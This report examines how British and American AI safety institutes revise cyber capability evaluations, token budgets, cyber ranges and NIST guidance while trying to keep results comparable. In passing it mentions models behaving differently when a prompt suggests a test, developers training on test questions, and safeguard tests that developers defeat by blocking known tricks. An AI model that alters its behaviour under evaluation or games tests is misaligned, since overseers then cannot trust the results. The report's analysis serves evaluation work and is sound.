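# Revising tests quickly or keeping standards stable: the choice facing early AI safety institutes

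## What AI safety institutes publish and who relies on it

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops ways of testing them. The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023. They give models tasks in subjects such as cyber-attack and biology to find out what the models could help a malicious person do, and they publish advice on how others should run such tests. Models improve so fast that a test that is hard when written can be easy for the next generation. But companies, courts and other governments can only plan around a test or document that stays the same for a while, so each institute has to decide how often to revise its work. Agencies for nuclear power, cars, workplaces and aircraft faced much the same decision in their first decades.

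### Testers without legal powers

The British institute grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. Ministers launched it as the AI Safety Institute that November at Bletchley Park, during the first international summit on AI safety. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, group it with the American institute and a Japanese one that followed in February 2024. All three were technical bodies whose remit was the safety of advanced systems, and none had regulatory powers. Britain committed around £100 million, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. By November 2024, nine countries and the European Union had formed an international network of these institutes. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one has also changed its name.

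The institutes' lack of legal power has advantages. Araujo and colleagues point out that an agency that can forbid things needs elaborate procedures and gets drawn into political fights. A body that only tests can stay small, hire specialists and keep up with the field. The main institute that does have legal power is the EU's AI Office, which both evaluates models and regulates AI across the European market.

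Elsewhere, testers see unreleased models because companies let them. At Bletchley, a group of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that governments could test their models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. By May 2024, three of the four major developers had failed to give the British institute the early access it wanted to their latest models, according to press reports cited in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). Later that year, Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* described government plans to give the institute a basis in statute. Two years on, it still has no legal power to compel access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The same paper reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the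 leading companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days.

Most institutes can't give orders, so their tests have an effect only when someone else acts on the results. What those people need from a test therefore matters a great deal.

### Tasks, protocols, guidance and thresholds

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to measure what it can do. The AI Safety Institute (2024), in its first account of its methods, used the word more broadly to include attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with ordinary tools such as web search. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed list of questions or tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that different testers can run it on many models. A benchmark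 score is only an estimate of how the model would do on other questions of the same sort. NIST, the US standards agency that includes the American institute, has used the results of 22 models on three common benchmarks to show how to calculate the uncertainty in that estimate.

The tasks go out of date first. The British institute found in its early work that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A second gain of that size would exceed 100%. Testers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models from one another.

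*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the present name of the network of institutes), defines an evaluation protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". A protocol specifies which tasks the testers include, how they word the prompts, what tools and how much computing the model gets, how many attempts it has and how they score the result. A model allowed to write more text while it works on a problem will often solve more problems, so an institute can raise a score by allowing more text, without changing the tasks or the model. Protocols change as testers learn how to get better work out of models, even if the task list stays the same.

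Guidance is an official document that recommends practices without binding anyone, and how quickly it is finished depends on public consultation. In January 2026 the American institute released a draft on how to run benchmarks and allowed 60 days for comments (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In November it released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. That draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), is open for comments for 90 days, until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the American government's current term for AI.) Some readers use drafts before they are final. The International Network's July 2026 advice built on the January document and cited it as an initial public draft.

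A standard is a published requirement or method that others use to design, judge or compare products. It may be voluntary or binding, so whether guidance counts as a standard depends partly on how readers use it. If enough buyers and auditors judge models by a piece of guidance, it works as a standard even if it isn't labelled as one. According to NIST, one purpose of AI standards is to establish agreement on basic concepts and terms, without which different organisations' test methods won't be compatible.

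The last category is thresholds, the results at which somebody should act, for instance by delaying a release or adding safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that the most advanced models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations, and named help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Six months later, Ilott and Leung described the specific thresholds as work still under way. Thresholds should probably change least often, because they reflect how much danger a society will accept, and a new model is no reason to revise that. But a threshold in the form of a score is meaningful only for the tasks and protocol used to produce the score. If testers double the computing budget, a model may cross the threshold even though the threshold hasn't changed.

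### What a company, a court and a foreign government need

Relying on a standard means acting on it in ways that are hard to undo if it changes. A company relies on a test when it hires staff, builds safeguards and sets a release date expecting that test to be used. These preparations take months, so the company needs to know months ahead what the testers will look for, how long they will take and what happens if the result is bad.

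Within three months of the Bletchley summit, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were asking how long the British tests would last and what the institute would do if it found flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that companies had agreed to testing before release and that the institute was putting this into practice, but he answered neither question. Six American companies later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December 2026, under what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as a nonbinding accord with the administration. Standards on internal controls are not due until the following January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company may have to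 choose its auditor before it can read the standards that the auditor will apply.

Courts judge past conduct. Suppose a company releases a model in March, a criminal uses it in September to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues. The judge has to decide whether the company tested the model properly in March. The judge needs a criterion that existed in writing in March and that an expert witness can apply again and get the same answer. If the institute replaced its protocol in June, the new version may be much better but of little use in this case.

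The institutes' early practice fits this need badly. The British institute kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and it gave companies feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy. Those terms were sensible for a new testing body, but a judge can't do much with results produced under them. The EU has come closer to meeting the need. The International Network notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and requires testers to show that their results hold outside the test as well as within it.

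A foreign government needs comparability, meaning that results from different models, dates or testers can be compared. Japan's institute announced at the start that it would do no research and development of its own, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to draw on its partners' evaluations. If Britain tests a model in the spring, and the United States tests its successor in the autumn under a different protocol and gets a higher score, officials in Tokyo can't tell whether the new model is more dangerous or the new test was easier. Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024 to make their testing "interoperable", and they have since run joint exercises. Shared software also helps, and several institutes use Inspect, a free British program for running evaluations, though two testers using the same program with different budgets will still get different numbers.

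Making results comparable can also lead testers to underestimate a model. The International Network advises testers always to score answers in the same way, but it is less strict about how they obtain them. A prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, and then identical instructions hide what the second model can do. Testers who want to know the most that each model can do have to adapt their instructions to each one.

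### The case for revising often

In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth gave the institute's argument for speed, which is that government can only keep pace with such rapidly moving technology "if it can ship fast and iterate". If the institute freezes a test, new models will all come to score near the top, and nobody will be able to tell which is the most dangerous, or by how much.

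The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that companies could also train a model on the questions that testers would use, or choose the evaluations that make it look good. A model can end up trained on test questions even if no one cheats, because public questions tend to end up in training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that, to avoid this problem, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data developers never see. Secrecy keeps the questions out of the training data, but it doesn't prevent saturation or stop a model from behaving differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The International Network tells evaluators to look for such changes in behaviour.

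The most serious danger is false reassurance. A protocol from 2024 might give a model a small budget and crude tools. A 2026 model that could carry out a whole cyber-attack with more resources might get stuck halfway under that protocol, score low and look harmless. Similarly, if testers of safeguards always try the same tricks, the developer can block those tricks, and the model passes while a new trick still works. Even a good test covers only the version that the testers saw, and the developer may alter the model before releasing it. When a model passes, a hospital may install it, or a minister may turn to other issues. An obsolete standard may therefore be worse than none, because without one people at least know that they don't know whether the model is safe. The British institute considers the science too immature for certification and says that its tests are not safety certificates.

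### The case for holding still

Even so, constant revision can be a mistake. If a ministry buys an AI system on condition that it passes the national institute's cyber test, and the test changes every few months, neither side knows what it has agreed to and the supplier can't price the risk. A developer that expects new requirements next quarter also has less reason to spend money on meeting the current ones, so frequent revision may leave models less safe than a slightly outdated rule that companies take seriously.

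Measuring trends also requires consistent tests. The AI Security Institute has found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This gap is among the most useful numbers an institute can give a government, because it indicates how long defenders have before everyone has access to a dangerous ability. But a gap can seem to narrow only because the tasks or budgets changed between measurements, unless the testers correct for it.

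A tester who can change the tasks, the budget and the pass mark at will can make almost any model pass or fail. A government might want a domestic company to do well or a foreign one to do badly, and the White House's request of September 2026 shows that governments care who gets to test what, and when. Even a tester acting in good faith can make the test easier or harder without noticing if they see the results before settling the scoring rule. The International Network therefore considers it best practice to write down and approve the plan before testing starts, and it asks evaluators who change a protocol during testing to record what they changed, why, and what difference it made. Outsiders can use these records to check the tester if the tester publishes them.

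How much the two arguments conflict depends on which of the four outputs has to change. New tasks disrupt the relying parties fairly little if the scoring and the threshold stay the same and the testers run the old and new tasks on some of the same models. A new protocol disrupts them more, because it can shift every score at once. Yet testers have good reason to keep changing their protocols, since each better way of drawing out a model's abilities means the earlier results were underestimates.

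## The British institute's cyber tests, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the British institute (AISI, under both its old and new names) has tested whether AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. It has had to keep making the tests harder. Testers first questioned models in a chat window, then set puzzles in which a model has to break into a small computer system, and later built simulated company networks for models to attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026.

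### Plans written before the model arrives

The earliest cyber results depended on expert opinion. Specialists from the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into small tasks and judged how well language models did each one compared with experts. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. But they had no comparison group working without AI, so they couldn't measure how much difference the models made. The AI Safety Institute published these findings in February 2024 with its statement of approach, where it admitted that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". It described itself as a secondary check and left decisions about release to the companies.

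By October 2024 the institute had tested several models before release and had a more definite procedure, which it described in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers start with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. If the results suggest a worrying advance on earlier models, the testers spend another week or two adapting prompts and tools to the new model and probing it by hand. A very large advance justifies several weeks of work by specialists, and sometimes a study of how much the model helps people. This procedure saves time, but if the automated tests understate a model's abilities, the testers won't go on to the more thorough tests. The institute listed this problem as an open question in 2024, and its later work on computing budgets suggests that the risk was real.

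Testers often had little time before a release, so AISI staff wrote, reviewed and approved the experiments, and a draft of the report, before they got access to the model. The plan covered the tasks, the scoring rules, the human or model scores to use as a baseline, and the kind of headline claim the results might support. It left out the final prompts and settings, because testers can't know what works on a model until they have tried it. They tuned these on one set of tasks and tested on another so that the tuning wouldn't inflate the score.

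Such a plan keeps testers honest during each test, but it doesn't make results comparable between models, because AISI could write a new plan each time. AISI also had little reason to avoid changing its tests, since it issued no certificates and no company lost an approval when it improved a test.

### From success rates to time horizons

Most of AISI's cyber puzzles are "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. A program can check the answer, so scoring needs no expert judgement. AISI sorts the tasks into levels, from those that suit a technical non-expert to those that need an expert. Each level is informative only for a while. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025, and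 a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

A time horizon puts tasks of every level on one scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method that AISI uses. Testers first need a human time for each task. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. The testers then run a model several times on every task and fit a curve to the results, since success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A common form of the curve is

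p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b measures how sharply its success falls off. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 0.25^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so two testers can publish very different figures for the same model just by choosing different success rates.

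AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses an 80% success rate as its threshold. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would reach that rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, and only when the model has 2.5 million tokens available for each task. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes.

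AISI knew that the budget was low. It kept the cap at 2.5 million so that it could compare new models with old ones, and because it couldn't calculate a horizon without a cap. With no cap, the best models succeeded at nearly everything, so the curve never fell to 80% within the range of the tasks. The cap made the tasks harder, roughly as a short time limit makes an exam harder. That kept the test informative for longer, but the resulting figure depends on how efficiently a model works as well as on what it can do.

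### The estimates from November 2025 to May 2026

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks was doubling about every 8 months. The AISI trends report gives this as an upper bound, so progress may have been faster. By mid-2025 the best models could complete cyber tasks of more than an hour with a 50% success rate, up from under ten minutes at the start of 2023.

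In February 2026 an internal estimate put the doubling time at 4.7 months. At that rate, growth is about 5.9-fold in one year and 34-fold in two, compared with about 2.8-fold and 8-fold if the doubling time is 8 months. A government that expected one-hour tasks to become eight-hour tasks in two years would, on the newer estimate, have to prepare for tasks that take about 34 hours, most of a working week.

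Some of the change may come from the choice of period. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The trends report's data began in early 2023 and so included slower years. The human times also differ, since the trends report used only expert estimates. The success rate doesn't explain the change, because AISI had found a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80%. AISI concludes that progress has sped up, and METR's results for software tasks support this, with an implied doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

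Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because it was running out of long tasks. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the testers removed the cap. With this suite, testers can't tell whether a model that never fails on the longest tasks has a horizon of 15 hours or 50.

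The February estimate looks fairly solid. When AISI left out any one of the earlier models, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check can't reveal an error that affects every model, such as the one that turned out to come from the low token budget.

### What happened at 50 million tokens

AISI had already begun to doubt tests with small token budgets. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely helped much, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests of newer models with much larger limits, run by the institute and the security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage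 points to the success rate. Testers therefore have no obvious point at which to stop, and each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

By April AISI was running two protocols. It kept the 2.5-million-token limit for its easier tasks, where it had results going back to models from 2022, and gave models 50 million tokens on the harder ones. This was a sensible compromise because it preserved the long record on the tasks where higher limits mattered least, and tested models more fairly on the tasks most relevant to danger.

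*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including two of AISI's cyber tests. Larger inference budgets substantially improved results in cyber-attack, mathematics and command-line work, and newer models usually gained the most. Scores also rose when models could submit several answers and, on some benchmarks, when they learned whether each answer was correct. The cyber tests told models when they had succeeded.

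AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, applied these findings to the time horizon. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget thus raised the estimate sevenfold, or by 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months of progress at the February rate.

AISI's suggested explanation is that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. At that rate, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would cover about an hour and 40 minutes of expert work. This is only a rough guide, since Mythos Preview had solved tasks of eight hours or more within that budget.

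The trend for models from the past year was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that means 60% more doublings in the same time, a doubling time of 4.7 months would shrink to 2.9, and growth over a year would rise from 5.9 times to about 17. AISI didn't publish those figures, and the two trends cover different periods, so they only illustrate the size of the effect. Its direction is clearer. AISI had fixed the token budget to make models comparable, but if newer models make better use of extra tokens, a cap lowers their results more than those of older models and makes progress look slower than it is.

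The 14-hour figure also needs some caution. In May the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate extends the curve beyond the data. AISI used a version of the curve-fitting method that discourages extreme values. This version can produce an estimate even when a model rarely fails, but the estimate then depends partly on the method. The 2-hour estimate at the old budget also looks low given Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks. The two results may be compatible, because failures on shorter tasks can lower a horizon and a fitted trend can run below the best model, but they suggest that the sevenfold difference is approximate.

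### Whether capability curves keep the old results usable

AISI no longer wants to describe a model's ability with a single score. It now tests the most advanced models at several budgets and plots how performance changes on what it calls a capability curve. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a minimum. AISI also reports which tasks a model can solve at all and how reliably it solves them, because averages hide the fact that newer models do worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

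The old results remain usable because a run with a large token budget can also be scored at a smaller one. If a model finds the flag after 20 million tokens, the run counts as a success at a budget of 50 million and a failure at 2.5 million. AISI scored runs this way in July. In principle, it can keep adding new models to the 2.5-million-token record without running them twice.

However, a model may behave differently when it has a higher token limit. If it is told that it has 50 million tokens, it may explore widely at first and perform worse at the 2.5-million mark than it would have with an actual cap there. AISI's long runs also use a tool that replaces the model's earlier work with a summary when its working memory fills up. In the main experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, the tool starts at 130,000 tokens, far below the old cap, so it could affect even the part of the curve that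 AISI would compare with older results. AISI could check for these effects by running a few models under both the old and new setups.

Extending the new record to older models is harder. On the easier tasks, AISI stopped its tests of older models at 2.5 million tokens, and a run that stopped there can't show what the model would have done with 20 times as many. The July comparison of trends covers only a year of models. To go back further, AISI would have to retest older models, which it can do only while developers still make them available. The task list also differs slightly between analyses. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 capture-the-flag tasks, while the July analysis of token needs used 78.

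Results from small budgets might still be worth reporting. McFadyen and colleagues point out that they indicate what people with few resources could do with a model, while results from large budgets show what a well-funded group could do. This is a good argument for publishing the whole curve, but a weaker one for reporting 2.5 million tokens in particular, because even with the limit at 50 million, AISI paid only about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive, which almost any criminal could afford.

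Anyone acting on the results still needs to know which token budget counts. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a safety threshold were set at 20%, a developer and a critic could accurately cite the same test to support opposite conclusions.

AISI proposes a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra computing stops enabling a model to solve new tasks. The idea works on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model levelled off within the usual budget. It is harder to apply to cyber tasks, since Mythos Preview was still making progress on AISI's simulated networks at 100 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also found that solutions from all four systems it tested, on four benchmarks, kept improving up to 100 million tokens, although the gains from additional tokens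 eventually shrank.

If performance never quite levels off, AISI will have to decide how small a gain it can ignore. Irregular has suggested measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra money goes mostly to runs that are unlikely to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable limit. But it will differ between models, and so will the minimum informative budget. An institute that sets its limit by either one will test each new model under different conditions and lose the comparability that the fixed cap was meant to protect.

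McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing successive models over the same wide range of budgets and comparing them at matching points. This seems the best of the available options. The common range keeps the comparison fair, and testers can extend it upwards for newer models without discarding the lower points. The approach costs more because every model needs long runs and several repeats. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but the predictions will be least certain for new models that use their tokens in new ways. No choice of budget makes up for a shortage of long tasks, and AISI needs a harder test once models solve everything in the suite at every budget of interest.

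### Test ranges that wear out

The harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, divides an attack on a small, weakly defended company into 32 steps. AISI counts the steps a model completes, so the range was useful long before any model finished it. This follows the October 2024 advice to give partial credit, which lets testers see a model approaching success.

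In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

A month later a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones, from 3 successes to 6, could be luck. Two equally good versions with nine successes between them in ten attempts each would split them at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more important because a model had now completed both of AISI's ranges. It also showed that a model's name doesn't identify exactly which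 version was tested. Anyone who relied on the April result for Mythos Preview was relying on a test of a version that a stronger one had already replaced.

In April, AISI had warned that ranges without defences would soon be unable to distinguish between the best models, and it planned new ones with monitoring, protective software and staff or systems that respond to an attack. Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges so far, is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, whereas AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether a model can find its own way into a network with no intentional route.

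The range took five months to design, build and secure, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

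At the February rate, the time horizon of the best models slightly more than doubles in the five months it takes to build a range. A team that designs a range to be just too hard for today's models should expect the next ones to solve it as soon as it opens, so it has to aim well beyond anything it can currently test. That is difficult to do accurately, and if the range is much too hard, testers learn only that every model fails. Partial credit helps with this problem, but not when a range is too easy.

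Token use on Zero Energy also supports the work on budgets. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At least half of those runs would have counted as failures under the 50-million-token limit that AISI used for its harder puzzles.

Testers can still compare models by time and cost on a range that the models always solve. The two successful models both scored 100%, but GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These differences may matter to a government as much as the score, since more people can attempt a cheaper attack.

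The results have several limits. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, so ordinary users wouldn't get the same performance. The network had automatic protection but nobody responding to the attack, and it lacked some recent security updates. It was also much smaller and tidier than a real company's network. Some of these features made the attack easier, but real networks often have weaknesses that Zero Energy didn't, such as old systems and careless users.

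The setup error is more awkward, because it let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines, a step the designers had meant to require. The models still had to defeat the internal defences, and GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do so from the same network. But the runs don't establish whether the two successful models could have completed the stage they skipped. AISI nevertheless considers the results of this faulty test to support OpenAI's judgement that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability.

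AISI expects to test other developers' models in future, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). If it corrects the error in the range first, those models will face a harder test than OpenAI's did, and a lower score won't prove that they are weaker. If it leaves the error in place, the comparison will be fair, but AISI will be using a test it knows to be faulty. It could avoid this choice by rerunning OpenAI's models on the corrected range. That would cost only a few hundred dollars a run, but OpenAI would have to supply versions without safeguards again.

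## The American institute's drafts, changes of name and common scale

The American institute also has to replace tests that become too easy for models, and its 2026 reports used a statistical method to do this while keeping new results comparable with old ones. Its written guidance has developed more slowly, and several documents have never been finalized. The institute has also had three names in three years.

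### From safety to super intelligence

The institute opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The institute had adopted the new name by mid-October, when it and the National Security Agency (2026) advised organisations on how to handle AI incidents.

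The 2025 change mattered more because it altered the institute's purpose. The original institute focused on the safety of advanced AI. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial systems, and Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page still describes it this way. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI", so the 2026 change seems not to have altered the mission.

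CAISI's tasks now include writing guidelines on the security of AI systems, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attack and biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Comparing models across countries gives the institute a strong reason to want a consistent scale. The institute is also less neutral, because it has a duty to promote American technology while measuring how far ahead American models are.

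The institute's testing work continued after the 2025 change. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. These built on earlier agreements that the institute had renegotiated to fit the Secretary's directives. Joint exercises with the British institute also continued. CAISI gained a new group of users when it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI at the point of purchase.

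The 2026 order shouldn't affect anyone who relies on an older document. Agencies have no deadline for changing their language and needn't alter what they have already issued, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order also defines super intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term in December. However, the institute's latest draft is numbered SP 2400-801, whereas the earlier ones ran from AI 800-1 to AI 800-4, so a contract that requires a supplier to follow "the NIST AI 800 series" might not cover it.

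### Finished research and unfinished advice

| Document | Subject | Public draft | Comments closed | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, first draft | Preventing misuse of powerful models | July 2024 | September 2024 | Second draft replaced it |
| AI 800-1, second draft | Same | January 2025 | March 2025 | None listed |
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks | 30 January 2026 | 31 March 2026 | None listed |
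| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | None listed | n/a | 19 February 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | None listed | n/a | Between February and May 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | 24 November 2026 | Open until 22 February 2027 | n/a |

All three documents that recommend practices are still drafts. The two finished documents report research. AI 800-3 sets out a statistical method, and AI 800-4 collects findings from workshops and published studies. NIST can finish a research report once its own staff are satisfied, but companies affected by a recommendation may object to it.

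NIST produced a second draft of AI 800-1 within six months of the first, which is quick for a government document. But that draft came out days before a new administration took office, and the institute's name changed five months later. No final version has appeared, and the change of government may explain that better than any technical problem does.

AI 800-2 belongs entirely to the CAISI period, so the same explanation doesn't apply. NIST described its contents as "preliminary best practices" and asked readers which were established and which were only emerging. Eight months after comments closed, NIST's news list for the institute had no final version. NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can't easily tell whether serious objections are delaying the document or the staff are busy with other things.

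A draft can be useful for a young subject. NIST can correct it without admitting that official advice was wrong, and readers know not to build too much on it. But these are advantages only if NIST keeps correcting the draft, because an unrevised draft goes out of date just as a final version would, and it lacks a final version's authority. The draft of AI 800-2 has gone out of date in this way, since it predates the British institute's main findings on token budgets, which came out between March and July 2026.

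The usual rules for NIST drafts fit AI testing badly. NIST's cyber-security drafts carry a notice that existing guidelines "remain operative" until a new publication is complete, so an agency can keep using an old guide while NIST debates the replacement. AI testing had no old guide, so people use the draft, as the international network of institutes did in its July advice. Some state laws now also refer to NIST's work.

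A company could still protect itself by naming a dated draft in its contracts, because the text of that version won't change. But NIST hasn't committed to that text, so if a dispute over a test reaches court, the other side can point out that the institute never adopted the document the company followed. On balance, the long draft periods look more like withholding commitment than staying flexible. NIST could fix much of this without finalising anything by publishing a new draft every six months or so with a list of changes.

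### Drafts for another body to finish

NIST has also tried writing drafts that it does not intend to adopt itself. In March 2025 it started a pilot project on "zero drafts", so called because they come before the first draft that a standards committee would normally write. The project aimed to speed up the writing of AI standards and let more people take part in it. Its first two subjects were the testing of AI systems and the documentation of models and data.

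NIST (2025) described a process in which its staff publish an outline, take comments, write a public draft and revise it in further rounds. They then submit the revised draft to a private standards organisation, which may develop it into a voluntary standard by consensus of its members. For the testing document, comments on the outline had to arrive by 12 September 2025 to influence the first full draft, and NIST would consider later ones for subsequent versions. Unlike the comments on AI 800-2, these comments become part of the public record.

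NIST plans to hand each zero draft to a standards organisation, but it seems to have no such plan for AI 800-1 and 800-2. The project speeds up only the early stages of writing a standard. The standards organisation still has to get its members to agree, and from then on it decides when to revise the text. If NIST later learns that a recommended test is misleading, it can only propose a change.

Progress on the testing document is hard to judge. In August 2026 NIST published a different draft on the subject, AI 200-2, with a 60-day comment period. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing assessments for a particular organisation. The announcement doesn't mention the zero draft. In it, NIST asks readers how to define "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification", so these basic terms were still open to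 discussion a year after the outline.

### How the common scale works

In autumn 2025 the institute published a report comparing several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models, one benchmark at a time. The gaps were widest in software and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. A gap measured on one benchmark can't be carried over to a new one.

By May 2026 the institute was combining its benchmarks into one scale, which it explained in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers developed to work out from one set of answers how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

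p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of success is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the task's difficulty cancels out. So if the formula is right, the stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task, and testers can measure it with any tasks they like.

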